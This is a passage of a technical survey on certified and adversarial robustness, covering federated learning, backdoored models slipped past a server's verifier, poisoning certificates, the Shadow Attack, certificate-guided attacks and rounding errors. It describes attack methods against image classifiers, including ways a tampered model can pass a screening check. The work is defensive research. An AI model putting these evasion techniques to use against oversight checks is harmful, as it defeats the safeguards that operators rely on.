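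Federated PGD training came closest to WAFL. Agnostic federated learning and DRFA, a version that needs less communication, did much worse, as expected, because they only reweight clients.

### A ball for each client

WAFL's ball can also cover changes in the mixture of clients, but it may have to be very large. Suppose client A's inputs all lie at one point, client B's all lie a distance of 1 away, and the ball's centre gives the two clients equal weight. If the model later serves only client B, half the probability has to move a distance of 1. The average squared distance is 0.5, so the ball needs a radius of √0.5 ≈ 0.71. A ball that large also contains distributions in which every input has moved by 0.71, and training against those may reduce accuracy a lot.

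*Distributionally Robust Federated Learning* (Bai, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving each client its own ball and allowing mixtures of distributions from different balls. In the example, two balls of radius zero already cover every mixture of A and B. When all the radii are zero, the method is the same as agnostic federated learning. In a simulation with two clients, WAFL always needed a larger radius to contain the true distribution with the same probability, and its ball then contained more distributions.

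Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data*, use the same kind of set and prove a bound on the true average loss. Let J be this loss, Ĵ the worst-case loss that exact training would reach, r the largest radius and h the largest Wasserstein distance between any two clients. If each client's ball contains its true distribution, then

> Ĵ − L · (2r + h) ≤ J ≤ Ĵ

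where L is again the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the input. The upper bound is the useful guarantee, and the lower bound limits how pessimistic it can be. Collecting more data allows a smaller r but does nothing about h.

The condition that every ball contains the true distribution is hard to meet for images. In m dimensions, the required radius shrinks roughly as the number of examples to the power −1/m (for m above four, if the cost is the squared distance). For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, halving the radius would take about 10⁹²⁵ times as many examples. The condition is also harder to meet with more clients. If each of 1,000 clients has a 99.9% chance that its ball contains its true distribution, the chance that all the balls do is only 37%. Liu and colleagues prove a higher probability of coverage for clients with similar data, since one client's ball may then contain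 every client's distribution.

A radius chosen to cover only sampling error does not cover an attack. To cover both, each ball's radius would have to increase by the size of the attack.

During training, clients attack their own examples, and the server raises the weight of clients with high robust losses. The convergence proof assumes that the loss is convex and that every client participates in every round. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version that allows some clients to skip a round and has participating clients take several local steps between averages, but its proven convergence rate is slower. The first paper tests the method on linear regression with three features and the second on predicting market demand, so neither shows how well it resists attacks on image classifiers.

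The methods cover the following sets of distributions:

| Method | Distributions covered | New mixtures of clients | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic federated learning | Every mixture of the clients' data | Yes | No |
| FedRobust | Each client's data after one affine change | No | Same change for all of a client's images |
| WAFL | One ball around a fixed mixture | Only if the ball is large enough | Yes, with a limit on the average change |
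| Bai and colleagues, Liu and colleagues | Mixtures of distributions from one ball per client | Yes | Yes, with a limit on each client's average change |

### Attacks that transfer between clients

In plain federated averaging, every client holds the same model. A client can therefore follow the training procedure honestly, then use its own copy to design adversarial examples against the other clients without access to their devices. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) points out that such attacks become more effective as the clients' models become more alike, so averaging improves accuracy but also helps the attacker.

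A valid certificate still holds against such an attacker, but models without certificates are more exposed. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studies the attack under FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that adds a penalty when local weights move away from the shared ones. The attacker uses its own local model, which may differ from the victim's.

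They relate the success of the attack to the difference between the two clients' class proportions, p_A for the attacker and p_V for the victim. The printed theorem contains two slips. It adds two quantities that the proof multiplies, and it sums p_V − p_A over all classes without absolute values, which always gives zero. With both corrected, the argument gives

> difference in loss ≤ K · Σ over classes c of | p_A(c) − p_V(c) |

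where K depends on the size of the gradients, the learning rate and the number of local steps since the last average. If the proportions are similar, an input that causes a high loss on the attacker's model also causes a high loss on the victim's. The reverse does not follow, because this is only an upper bound, and clients with very different data may still be vulnerable to each other's attacks. The argument also assumes that images of the same class look alike on every client. In experiments, the difference in loss did tend to grow with the difference in class proportions, with rank correlations of over 0.4 on one data set and over 0.5 on the other.

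Xiong and colleagues then tested adversarial training combined with a filter. The filter breaks each image into components by singular value decomposition and learns which ones to weaken. The table shows the lowest accuracy across four transfer attacks at 8/255. "Unaltered" means adversarial training without the filter.

| Data, split and network | Unaltered | No defence | Adversarial training | With filter |
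|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even, VGG11 | 93.53% | under 1% | 78.01% | 79.87% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven, VGG11 | 86.14% | under 1% | 45.14% | 49.89% |
| CIFAR-10, even, WideResNet | 85.97% | under 1% | 78.22% | 82.50% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven, WideResNet | 74.5% | under 1% | 45.68% | 54.11% |
| SVHN, even, VGG11 | 95.69% | under 1% | 42.93% | 45.55% |
| SVHN, uneven, VGG11 | 93.56% | under 1% | 27.38% | 28.48% |

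Without a defence, uneven data did not protect the models, and their accuracy under attack stayed below 1%. With adversarial training, the uneven split made the models much more vulnerable. VGG11's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 7 points on unaltered images but by 33 points under attack. Some of this may be because clients in the uneven setting made three passes through their data between averages instead of one. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that Chen's finding about mildly uneven data holds more generally.

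The CIFAR-10 figures for the even split almost certainly overstate robustness. The best models on RobustBench keep about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius, and a small network like VGG11 is unlikely to be more robust. A client in plain federated averaging would have the victim's exact weights and could attack them directly. Xiong and colleagues also do not report testing an attack designed to get past the filter.

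Personalisation makes the clients' models less alike, so attacks should transfer less well between them. But in experiments by Alfarra and colleagues, models that moved away from the shared one lost certified robustness. Personalising a model to resist attacks from other participants may therefore make it more vulnerable to an attacker who obtains the personalised model.

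## Federated adversarial training with malicious clients

A malicious client can ignore the training procedure and send the server any weights it likes. The most dangerous weights produce a model that passes the usual robustness tests but has a weakness only the attacker knows. In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021) tried to catch such models by running a verifier on the shared model after every round.

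### When malicious clients outnumber honest ones

Under plain federated averaging, a single client can control the result by sending a large enough update. Robust averaging rules limit this, and a common one takes the median of the clients' values for each weight. With five clients, two malicious ones cannot push the median outside the range of the honest values, but three can set it to anything.

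Servers usually sample only a few clients per round, so malicious clients can form a majority of a round even if they are a minority overall. Zizzo and colleagues simulated 500 clients, 175 (35%) of them malicious, and drew five at random for each round. At least three of the five are then malicious in about 23% of rounds. If only 10% of the clients were malicious, this would happen in about 0.8% of rounds, but there would still be about an 80% chance of at least one such round in 200.

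In the experiments, the attacker waits until training has nearly finished and malicious clients have a majority, then replaces the shared model with one of two tampered versions.

The first uses defensive distillation, an old defence that mainly hides gradients. The attacker trains the network with its class scores divided by a constant, such as 100, and then removes the division. A gap of 2 between two scores becomes 200, which is large enough for the rounding problem described under AutoAttack to stop PGD. The attacker can recover the gradient by restoring the division when designing adversarial examples.

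The second has a backdoor, a pattern that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. The pattern is a set of faint vertical stripes that change pixels by at most 0.1 on MNIST and 6/255 on CIFAR-10. Both are below the budgets of 0.25 and 8/255 used for adversarial training.

### Zonotopes

The server's verifier uses zonotopes, which give tighter bounds than intervals because they record where each uncertainty came from. A zonotope writes every number in the network as a centre plus a weighted sum of error terms, each between −1 and 1. In the toy network from the section on certified training, the inputs are x₁ = 1 + 0.1e₁ and x₂ = 1 + 0.1e₂, so the hidden units receive

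> x₁ + x₂ = 2 + 0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂  x₁ − x₂ = 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂

The first is always positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the verifier encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines and adds a new error term, e₃, for the gap between them. This gives 0.05 + 0.05e₁ − 0.05e₂ + 0.05e₃. Subtracting it from the first unit's output gives

> y = 1.95 + 0.05e₁ + 0.15e₂ − 0.05e₃ ≥ 1.7

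IBP's lower bound was 1.6. In a deep network, each undecided ReLU adds another error term, and verification can take a few seconds per image.

### The acceptance rule

The server needs its own labelled images, which no client uses for training. After each round it measures four quantities on the aggregated model:

- accuracy on unaltered images
- accuracy under PGD
- certified accuracy
- average certifiable loss

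The certifiable loss of an image is the verifier's upper bound on how far any wrong class's score could exceed the correct class's score, or zero if the image is certified. The server accepts the new model if each accuracy is at least 90% of its value in the previous round and the certifiable loss has changed by no more than 10%. Otherwise, it skips the round.

The table compares an honestly trained model with the two tampered ones. "Small" means a radius of 0.1 on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10, and "full" means the training radius, which is 0.25 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The server certified 1,000 images on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

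| Model | Unaltered | PGD, full | Certified, small | Loss, small | Loss, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, honest | 98.78% | 92.03% | 91.4% | 0.15 | 33 |
| MNIST, distilled | 97.23% | 95.22% | 0.0% | 8,500 | 44,000 |
| MNIST, backdoored | 98.81% | 94.10% | 0.0% | 51 | 202 |
| CIFAR-10, honest | 72.71% | 40.24% | 60.0% | 0.13 | 5,400 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 78.35% | 44.17% | 0.0% | 2.1 million | 370 million |
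| CIFAR-10, backdoored | 74.70% | 32.47% | 41.0% | 1.14 | 15,000 |

On MNIST, both tampered models look more robust than the honest one under PGD. Certified accuracy at the full radius is 0.0% for every model, so it can't distinguish them. At a radius of 0.1, 91.4% of the images are certified for the honest model and none for the tampered ones.

On CIFAR-10, the verifier certifies the backdoored model on 41% of images and the honest model on 60%. The rule rejects the backdoored model because it falls below 54%, which is 90% of the honest model's figure. The drop in PGD accuracy would also have led to rejection, so the verifier wasn't needed in this case.

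A failed certificate does not prove that anyone tampered with the model. The CIFAR-10 stripes are six times larger than the certified radius, so the backdoor can be neither detected nor ruled out from the certificates themselves. The check works on CIFAR-10 because tampering also loosened the verifier's bounds. On MNIST the protection is more direct, because the stripes cannot change the model's prediction on any image certified at 0.1.

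Certifiable loss is also unreliable on its own. Dividing all the class scores by six divides the loss by six without changing any prediction, which would bring the backdoored MNIST model's loss at the full radius close to the honest model's. This rescaling doesn't affect certified accuracy, so the server should also check certified accuracy at a radius where it is high for honest models.

A rule that compares each round only with the previous one can miss gradual damage. Seven successive drops of 10% would pass and cut certified accuracy by more than half. Zizzo and colleagues assume that attackers cannot coordinate over several rounds because they join at random. In their simulation, however, malicious clients would control nearly a quarter of the rounds. The honest rounds in between might repair some of the damage.

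### An attacker who knows which images the server checks

An attacker cannot make a sound verifier certify a vulnerable image, but verification is slow, so the server can check only a limited number of images. Zizzo and colleagues therefore tested an attacker who knows which images the server will check. The attacker further trains a distilled model to match the expected certification results on those images while staying vulnerable on others. The same approach failed with the backdoored model because the extra training removed the backdoor.

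On MNIST, the outcome depended on what the server measured. When the server checked only certified accuracy at 0.1, the attacker could produce a model that passed every test but was weak against changes of up to 0.25. The defence still protected against changes of up to 0.1. The more images the attacker had to certify, the more robust the model became on the whole test set.

When the server also checked certifiable loss at 0.25, the attack worked only for small sets of images. With 500 images, it had found no solution after 72 hours, and the server checks 1,000. On CIFAR-10, the attack never produced a working model. Zizzo and colleagues suspect that the network was too small to meet both goals, so a larger one might be easier to attack. These results cover one attack design and do not prove that every accepted model is robust. Choosing new images each round would make this attack harder,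 if the server has enough images.

### Certified training in a federation

Zizzo and colleagues decided against certified training for the clients because it reduces accuracy on unaltered images more than adversarial training does, and can also reduce accuracy under PGD. They also thought researchers should first understand why training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks. Certified training would not remove the need for screening, since a malicious client can ignore any training procedure.

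Nobody appears to have published a federated version of IBP training since then. Fed-SmoothAdv and the work of Alfarra and colleagues certify federated models with randomized smoothing and assume honest clients. *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (2026) uses interval bounds to verify a model after training. The model is a probability distribution over weights, and the method certifies sets of weights that hold 72% to 91% of the probability. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) applies intervals to the weights throughout training to bound the effect of poisoned data.

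### Certificates against poisoning

Unlike the certificates above, a poisoning certificate proves that malicious clients could not have changed the model's prediction on a given input by interfering with training. It doesn't cover later changes to that input.

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the clients into groups, trains a separate model for each group and lets the models vote. The server assigns clients by hashing their user IDs, so a malicious client can't choose its group and can change at most one vote. For example, suppose 390 of 500 models classify a digit as 7 and 60 classify it as 1. With 164 malicious clients, the worst possible result is 226 votes to 224, so the prediction is still 7. With 165, the vote could be tied, and the prediction would change to 1 because ties go to the lower class number. The certificate therefore covers up to 164 malicious clients.

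The proof holds for any attack and any training algorithm. With 1,000 clients, 100 of them malicious, and 500 groups, the method certifies 81% of MNIST test images when the data are evenly spread. A single shared model trained by federated averaging certifies none with even one malicious client. More groups can tolerate more malicious clients, but each model then learns from less data and becomes less accurate. The server must also run all 500 models for every prediction.

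Random groups work badly when clients hold very different data, because a model can't recognise a class that no client in its group has. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura et al., 2026) simulates 100 clients, each with images of only two digits. The server estimates each client's type of data from one trial update, then builds 20 groups with one client of each type. With 50 training images per client, certified accuracy on MNIST stays above 60% with up to nine malicious clients, compared with up to three malicious clients for random groups.

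This grouping weakens the guarantee. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious client can manipulate its trial update to influence which group it joins. The proof assumes that each malicious client affects only one group. However, the server clusters all the updates together, so one false update might also move other clients and affect several groups. Strictly, the certificate holds only if every client behaves honestly until the groups are fixed.

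Voting could in principle be combined with certificates for altered inputs. If 390 of 500 models are certified to answer "7" everywhere in a ball around the image, the vote remains "7" under any change within the ball, even with up to 139 malicious clients. Training that many certifiable models on so little data each would be difficult.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, keep a single model and bound the size of the backdoor pattern that malicious clients add to their training data. In each round, the server limits the length of the weight vector to ρ and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the weights. At test time, 1,000 noisy copies of the final model vote. If the top two classes have probabilities pA and pB, the answer is the same as without the attack as long as the KL divergence between the clean and poisoned weight distributions is at most

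> −ln( 1 − (√pA − √pB)² )

For pA = 0.7 and pB = 0.1, this limit is about 0.32. The divergence increases with the size of the pattern, the number of malicious clients and the share of poisoned data.

Each later round without an attack multiplies the bound on the divergence by 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1. If ρ is three times σ, 1,000 such rounds shrink the bound by about 93%. But Cao and colleagues give CRFL's default settings as ρ = 15 and σ = 0.01. The factor is then practically 1, so later rounds add practically nothing to the certificate.

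CRFL's proof requires a convex loss, and Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression. The proof also assumes that the malicious clients attack together in one round and otherwise follow the procedure. Cao and colleagues object that a real attacker can change its data without limit or send arbitrary weights, so they put CRFL's certified accuracy at zero with one malicious client. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against a newer backdoor attack and found that adding enough noise to stop it in most rounds reduced the model's accuracy on the main task by nearly half.

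### Corrupted predictions at test time

In federated inference, clients keep their own models and send the server only their predicted class probabilities for each input. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani et al., 2025) studies what happens when up to f of n clients send false probabilities, possibly different clients each time.

The server can use a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values for each class before averaging. This keeps the result close to the honest average, but a small error can still change the answer. If the honest average is 0.50 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog", an error of 0.01 in each is enough to reverse their order.

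Dhasade and colleagues prove that the answer cannot change if the gap between the top two classes in the honest average is at least

> 2 · ( √(κn/(n − f)) + √(f/(n − f)) ) · σₓ

where κ = 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)). For each class, they compute the standard deviation of the clients' honest probabilities, and σₓ is the largest of these. With 17 clients and four corruptions, the gap must be at least 5.6σₓ.

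This condition is strict. If 16 clients are certain of "cat" and one is certain of "dog", the gap is 0.88, but the theorem requires 1.32, which is impossible because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. A simple majority vote is provably safe here, since four corrupted clients can only reduce the "cat" votes from 16 to 12, which is still a majority.

Dhasade and colleagues also train a small neural network to combine the clients' predictions. During training, an attack picks up to f clients and replaces their probabilities with the most damaging ones it can find, and the network learns to answer correctly anyway. This resembles the threat model in which an attacker can change a few pixels anywhere in an image, with clients in place of pixels. At test time, a trimmed mean inside the network further limits any one client's influence.

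The table shows the lowest accuracy under six attacks, with 17 clients and four corruptions. AG-News is a collection of news articles sorted by topic.

| Data set | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24.6% | 27.2% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.3% | 44.9% | 49.6% |
| AG-News | 54.9% | 55.3% | 77.5% |

These figures are empirical. A second theorem covers the trained network, but the gap it requires grows with the network's Lipschitz constants, which adversarial training does not directly limit.

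## Attacks that go outside the certified set

A certificate describes the input the classifier receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the alteration moved the input well into the region of a wrong class, the classifier misclassifies it and the verifier correctly proves that the wrong answer is stable.

This can happen with the linear classifier from the first section, which has weights (2, −1) and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. The input (1, 0.5) has a score of 1.5 and a certified l-infinity radius of 0.5. An attacker who moves each coordinate by 1 can reach (0, 1.5), where the score is −1.5 and the answer is "negative". The certified radius there is also 0.5, and the certificates for both inputs are correct.

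Two certified balls with different labels can't overlap. To turn an image with certified radius R into one with a wrong label and certified radius R′, the attacker therefore has to move it by at least R + R′. In the example, this minimum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is exactly how far the image was moved. Such an attack always leaves the certified set, so it doesn't refute any certificate. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler et al., 2025) reports a different problem, a programming error that made one certifier produce false certificates.

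### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, designed an attack to produce wrong answers with large certificates. PGD limits the size of the change, but their Shadow Attack has no fixed limit and instead penalises what would make the change visible. For each wrong class, it looks for the change δ that maximises

> −loss(x + δ, wrong class) − λc · C(δ) − λtv · TV(δ) − λs · D(δ)

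C is the average change in each colour channel. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of δ, so it is low when the change is smooth. D measures how differently δ affects red, green and blue. The λs set the weight of each penalty. The attack tries the wrong classes and keeps the best result.

A smooth change to an image can be faint and still have a large norm. Darkening every colour value of a full-size ImageNet photograph by 1/255 is a change with an l2 norm of about 1.5, which is larger than most certified radii on that data set.

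Against randomized smoothing, the attack averages the loss over 400 noisy copies of the image. This pushes nearly all the copies into the same wrong class, which also produces a large certified radius. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked images on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. The attack succeeded on all of them when it could change the three colour channels separately, and on 98.5% when it could only make pixels lighter or darker. The table shows the mean certified radius before and after the attack.

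| Data set | σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that attacked images have larger certified radii than natural ones on average. This holds at every noise level on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the radii are almost equal at σ = 0.25 and clearly smaller for attacked images at the two higher levels. The ImageNet results may differ because they tried only ten wrong classes per image, as trying all 999 would have taken too much computation.

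On CIFAR-10, a user can't filter out these attacks by requiring a large radius. At σ = 0.5, a minimum radius of 0.5 would probably reject more natural images than attacked ones. SmoothAdv, the adversarially trained version of smoothing, raised the mean radius of natural images from 0.47 to 0.60, but attacked images still averaged 0.65.

The attack also works on CROWN-IBP networks, which provide certificates for small changes to every pixel. For these networks, it uses their training loss to search for an image that the verifier will certify with the wrong label. The table gives averages over nine small and eight large CIFAR-10 networks at each radius.

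| Radius and networks | Natural images, correct and certified | Attacked images, wrong and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255, small | 42.5% | 46.1% |
| 2/255, large | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| 8/255, small | 27.9% | 33.1% |
| 8/255, large | 28.8% | 32.7% |

In all four groups, the attack obtained a certificate for a wrong answer more often than natural images received one for the right answer. (The paper's text reports a success rate of roughly 15% at 2/255, but its table implies 46% to 50%.) The certified accuracies in the middle column are still correct, because they cover only changes of at most 2/255 or 8/255, and this attack makes larger ones.

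This is more serious if people would not notice the changes. Ghiasi and colleagues claim that the images look natural, but they support the claim with examples rather than a test on human viewers.

### Certificates as a guide for attackers

A certificate also tells an attacker where not to search. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, used this to find smaller adversarial examples. Their attack has two stages:

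1. While the label is still correct, compute the certified radius at the current point and step just beyond it, in the direction that most quickly closes the gap between the top two classes.
2. Once the label is wrong, compute the certified radius again and move back towards the original image by slightly less than that radius. The certificate guarantees that the label stays wrong.

For example, suppose the decision boundary lies 1.0 from the image and every certificate covers 60% of the distance to it. The first three steps take the attacker to just past 0.6, 0.84 and 0.94. If the next step overshoots to 1.1, the certificate there has a radius of 0.06, so the attacker can move back to about 1.04. With a second certificate, the attacker can move back to about 1.02.

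The table compares this attack with PGD on smoothed classifiers. The sizes are median l2 lengths.

| Data set | σ | Success, guided | Success, PGD | Size, guided | Size, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| | 1.0 | 97% | 99% | 2.23 | 2.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| | 1.0 | 96% | 99% | 1.26 | 1.46 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 |
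| | 1.0 | 52% | 91% | 1.43 | 3.42 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the guided attack and PGD succeeded about equally often, and the guided attack's changes were 7% to 15% smaller. It was also faster, taking 0.53 seconds per CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5 compared with 2.17 for PGD. The much larger reductions on ImageNet are unreliable because the medians cover successful attacks only, and the guided attack failed on many images where PGD could succeed. If those were the harder images, leaving them out lowered the guided attack's median.

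On CIFAR-10, the guided attack's changes were typically 56% larger than the certified radius. For a typical attacked image, the certified radius is therefore at least 64% of the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Cullen and colleagues stress that their attack breaks no individual certificate. They recommend keeping both the certificates and the class probabilities secret, because an attacker who knows σ can recompute the certificates from the probabilities. The attack beats the alternatives even with only a rough estimate of σ. Secrecy doesn't protect against attackers who have the model, because they can compute the certificates directly. It could slow down attackers without the model, who would first have to build a substitute.

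The same idea works for image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (2023) computes a certified radius for each pixel's label and concentrates the attack on pixels with small radii, whose labels are easier to change.

Choosing a model's settings to maximise certified robustness may help an attacker, even one without access to the certificates. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) tested smoothing against black-box attacks, which use only the model's outputs. The settings that gave high certified robustness were very different from those that stopped the attacks while preserving accuracy. Certified accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing the noise level when the expected attacks are mainly black-box.

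### Whether certified robustness implies security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure. They give four main reasons:

- A certificate does not reveal whether the input has been attacked.
- A certificate in one norm may say little about attacks measured in another.
- Practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes.
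- The word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect more protection than they get.

The first point is correct, as the linear example shows, but Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, had already proved a result that seems to contradict it. They consider a system that answers only if it can certify the received input at radius ε. If it answers, and the attacker changed the input by at most ε, the original input lies inside the certified ball, so the attack has not changed the label.

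The two results are consistent because Mangal and colleagues limit the attacker to ε, while the position paper does not. When the system gives a certified answer, either it would have given the same answer to the original image or the attacker moved the image by more than ε. The user can't tell from the certificate which is true. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker limited to ε can still make the system refuse to answer.

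The choice of norm can matter more when attacks are larger. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) tested BRONet, a CIFAR-10 network built for l2 certificates, against l-infinity attacks. At 2/255, BRONet kept 68.8% accuracy, slightly more than the 65.8% of a SABR network trained for l-infinity attacks of that size. At 8/255, it kept 21.0%, compared with 35.7% for a SABR network trained at that radius.

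At an l∞ perturbation size of 2/255, BRONet's accuracy under attack is 68.8%, much higher than its proof guarantees. Covering every perturbation of that size requires an l2 radius of 0.435, and BRONet certifies 42.5% of images at the slightly smaller radius of 0.42. Its true robust accuracy at 2/255 therefore lies between about 42% and 68.8%.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Certified robustness varied much more between seeds than accuracy did, and the variation was larger than most of the improvements reported in papers on certified robustness. Networks from the better seeds did not always keep their advantage on a second test set. Each certificate remains valid, but a difference between two published certified accuracies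 may come from lucky seeds and is therefore weak evidence that one training method is better.

One reason Mangal and colleagues give for continuing to certify norm balls is that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of size ε. To prove this bound for new inputs, they assume that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that no change within ε alters an input's true label. The second assumption is doubtful for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, because Bartoldson estimates that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label.

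They also argue that nobody can formally define the set of images that "look the same" to a person. A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker could fool both networks at once. Norm balls are at least precise, and researchers can apply them to other kinds of change, such as rotation, where certificates limit the angle.

Mangal and colleagues also describe robustness inside a norm ball as a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses. This makes sense if the attacker can edit the image file, because a model that fails under tiny edits also fails under any broader set of edits that includes them. It makes less sense if the attacker can only put a printed sticker on an object, since a sticker cannot make small, precise changes to every pixel. Mangal and colleagues concede that the practical impact of this research is unclear and that few organisations use certified defences.

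The two papers therefore agree that the theorems are true but disagree about how useful they are. The position paper is most convincing about how people present certificates. A user who sees a large radius next to a prediction may infer that the prediction is correct, and the Shadow Attack's CIFAR-10 results show that this inference can be badly wrong.

### Fog, blur and brightness

Natural changes to an image are often far larger than any certified radius. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) measured how such changes affect smoothed classifiers, using versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. The table gives average certified radii for models trained with Gaussian noise, at σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet.

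| Test images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.461 | 0.600 |
| Noise, pixelation, JPEG compression | 0.435 | 0.385 |
| Blur, elastic distortion | 0.353 | 0.228 |
| Fog, frost, snow, brightness, contrast | 0.301 | 0.155 |

Corruptions such as fog and low contrast reduce the average certified radius by 35% on CIFAR-10 and 74% on ImageNet. They mostly affect gradual changes across the picture, where natural images have most of their power. Gaussian noise has equal power at every scale, so it mainly disturbs the fine detail, where natural images have less power. Training on noise probably teaches the network to ignore fine detail and rely on the broad patterns that fog and low contrast alter. SmoothAdv had larger radii on unaltered images but showed the same weakness.

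In the same study, models trained for empirical robustness, without certificates, kept high accuracy on all three groups of corruptions. This does not prove that they are better, because a certified radius can shrink a lot before the answer changes. With σ = 0.25, if the share of noisy copies labeled correctly falls from 99% to 80%, the radius falls from 0.58 to 0.21 but the answer stays the same. The average radius also gives too much weight to easy images, one of the flaws that Sun and colleagues (a different Sun) identified.

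Training on more varied images helps, but much of the improvement comes from penalizing inconsistent predictions. Sun and Mehra's group proposed FourierMix, which randomly alters training images at every scale, and combined it with such a penalty. On corrupted ImageNet images, this raised the average radius from 0.256 to 0.397, but a simpler consistency penalty with Gaussian noise alone raised it to 0.395. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average radius was 0.363 with noise training, 0.439 with the simpler penalty and 0.460 with the full method.

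In *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), a smoothed classifier trained with SmoothAdv was less reliable on brightened MNIST digits than one trained with Gaussian noise. It classified 68.7% of them correctly, compared with 91.6% for the Gaussian-trained model.

Ordinary adversarial training also has mixed effects. It greatly improves accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but *MNIST-C* (2019), which introduced a set of corrupted digits, found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on them.

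In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) compared adversarial training with certified training for l-infinity attacks. They divided each network's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on unaltered ones. By this measure, certified training improved on ordinary training for every MNIST corruption except brightness, where adversarial training failed too. Certified training did better than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges but worse on images with an added stripe. On CIFAR-10, both methods helped with blur and noise but failed on brightness and contrast.

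This ratio makes certified training look better than it would in use because it ignores the accuracy lost on unaltered images. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified method MTL-IBP classifies 54.28% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 78.71% for PGD training and 91.27% for ordinary training. Even if a corruption didn't reduce the MTL-IBP network's accuracy, the PGD-trained network would be more accurate if it kept at least 69% of its original accuracy, and the ordinary network would be if it kept at least 60%.

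Mao and colleagues also found no strong correlation on MNIST between how certified networks ranked on certified accuracy and how they ranked on robustness to corruptions. The radius used in training made little difference in most cases.

A certificate designed for a particular corruption is more useful. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to changes such as rotational and zoom blur. On four kinds of blur in the corrupted CIFAR-10 set, its models were 70.5% to 77.1% accurate, slightly more accurate than TSS and AugMix, a training method that provides no certificates.

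If no formula describes the corruption, a generator can learn it from examples. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) uses a generator that takes an image and a list of numbers, called a code, and produces an altered image. The perturbation set contains every image the generator can produce from codes up to a certain length. Smoothing over the codes gives a certificate for the whole set. For CIFAR-10, codes of length up to 3.9 capture most defocus blur and JPEG compression, so certificates of that size cover these corruptions as far as the generator reproduces them. The highest noise level could in theory certify codes up to length 10.2, but it requires random codes of length about 23, close to the edge of what the generator has learned, which may limit how many images the method can certify.

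## Certificates broken by rounding error

Rounding error can make a certificate false by producing an adversarial example inside the certified set. The attacks in the previous section instead changed an image by more than its certificate allowed. Most robustness proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but networks run in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. Many verifiers also calculate in floating point, so they can make rounding errors of their own.

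### A sum that depends on its order

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a classifier answers "positive" when this score is above 0.5:

> score = 100 + x₁ + x₂ − 100

At the input (0.4, 0.4) the exact score is 0.8, but the computed score depends on the order of the steps:

- From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again, so the score is 0.
- If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8. Adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101, so the score is 1.
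- If it subtracts 100 from 100 first, the score is 0.8.

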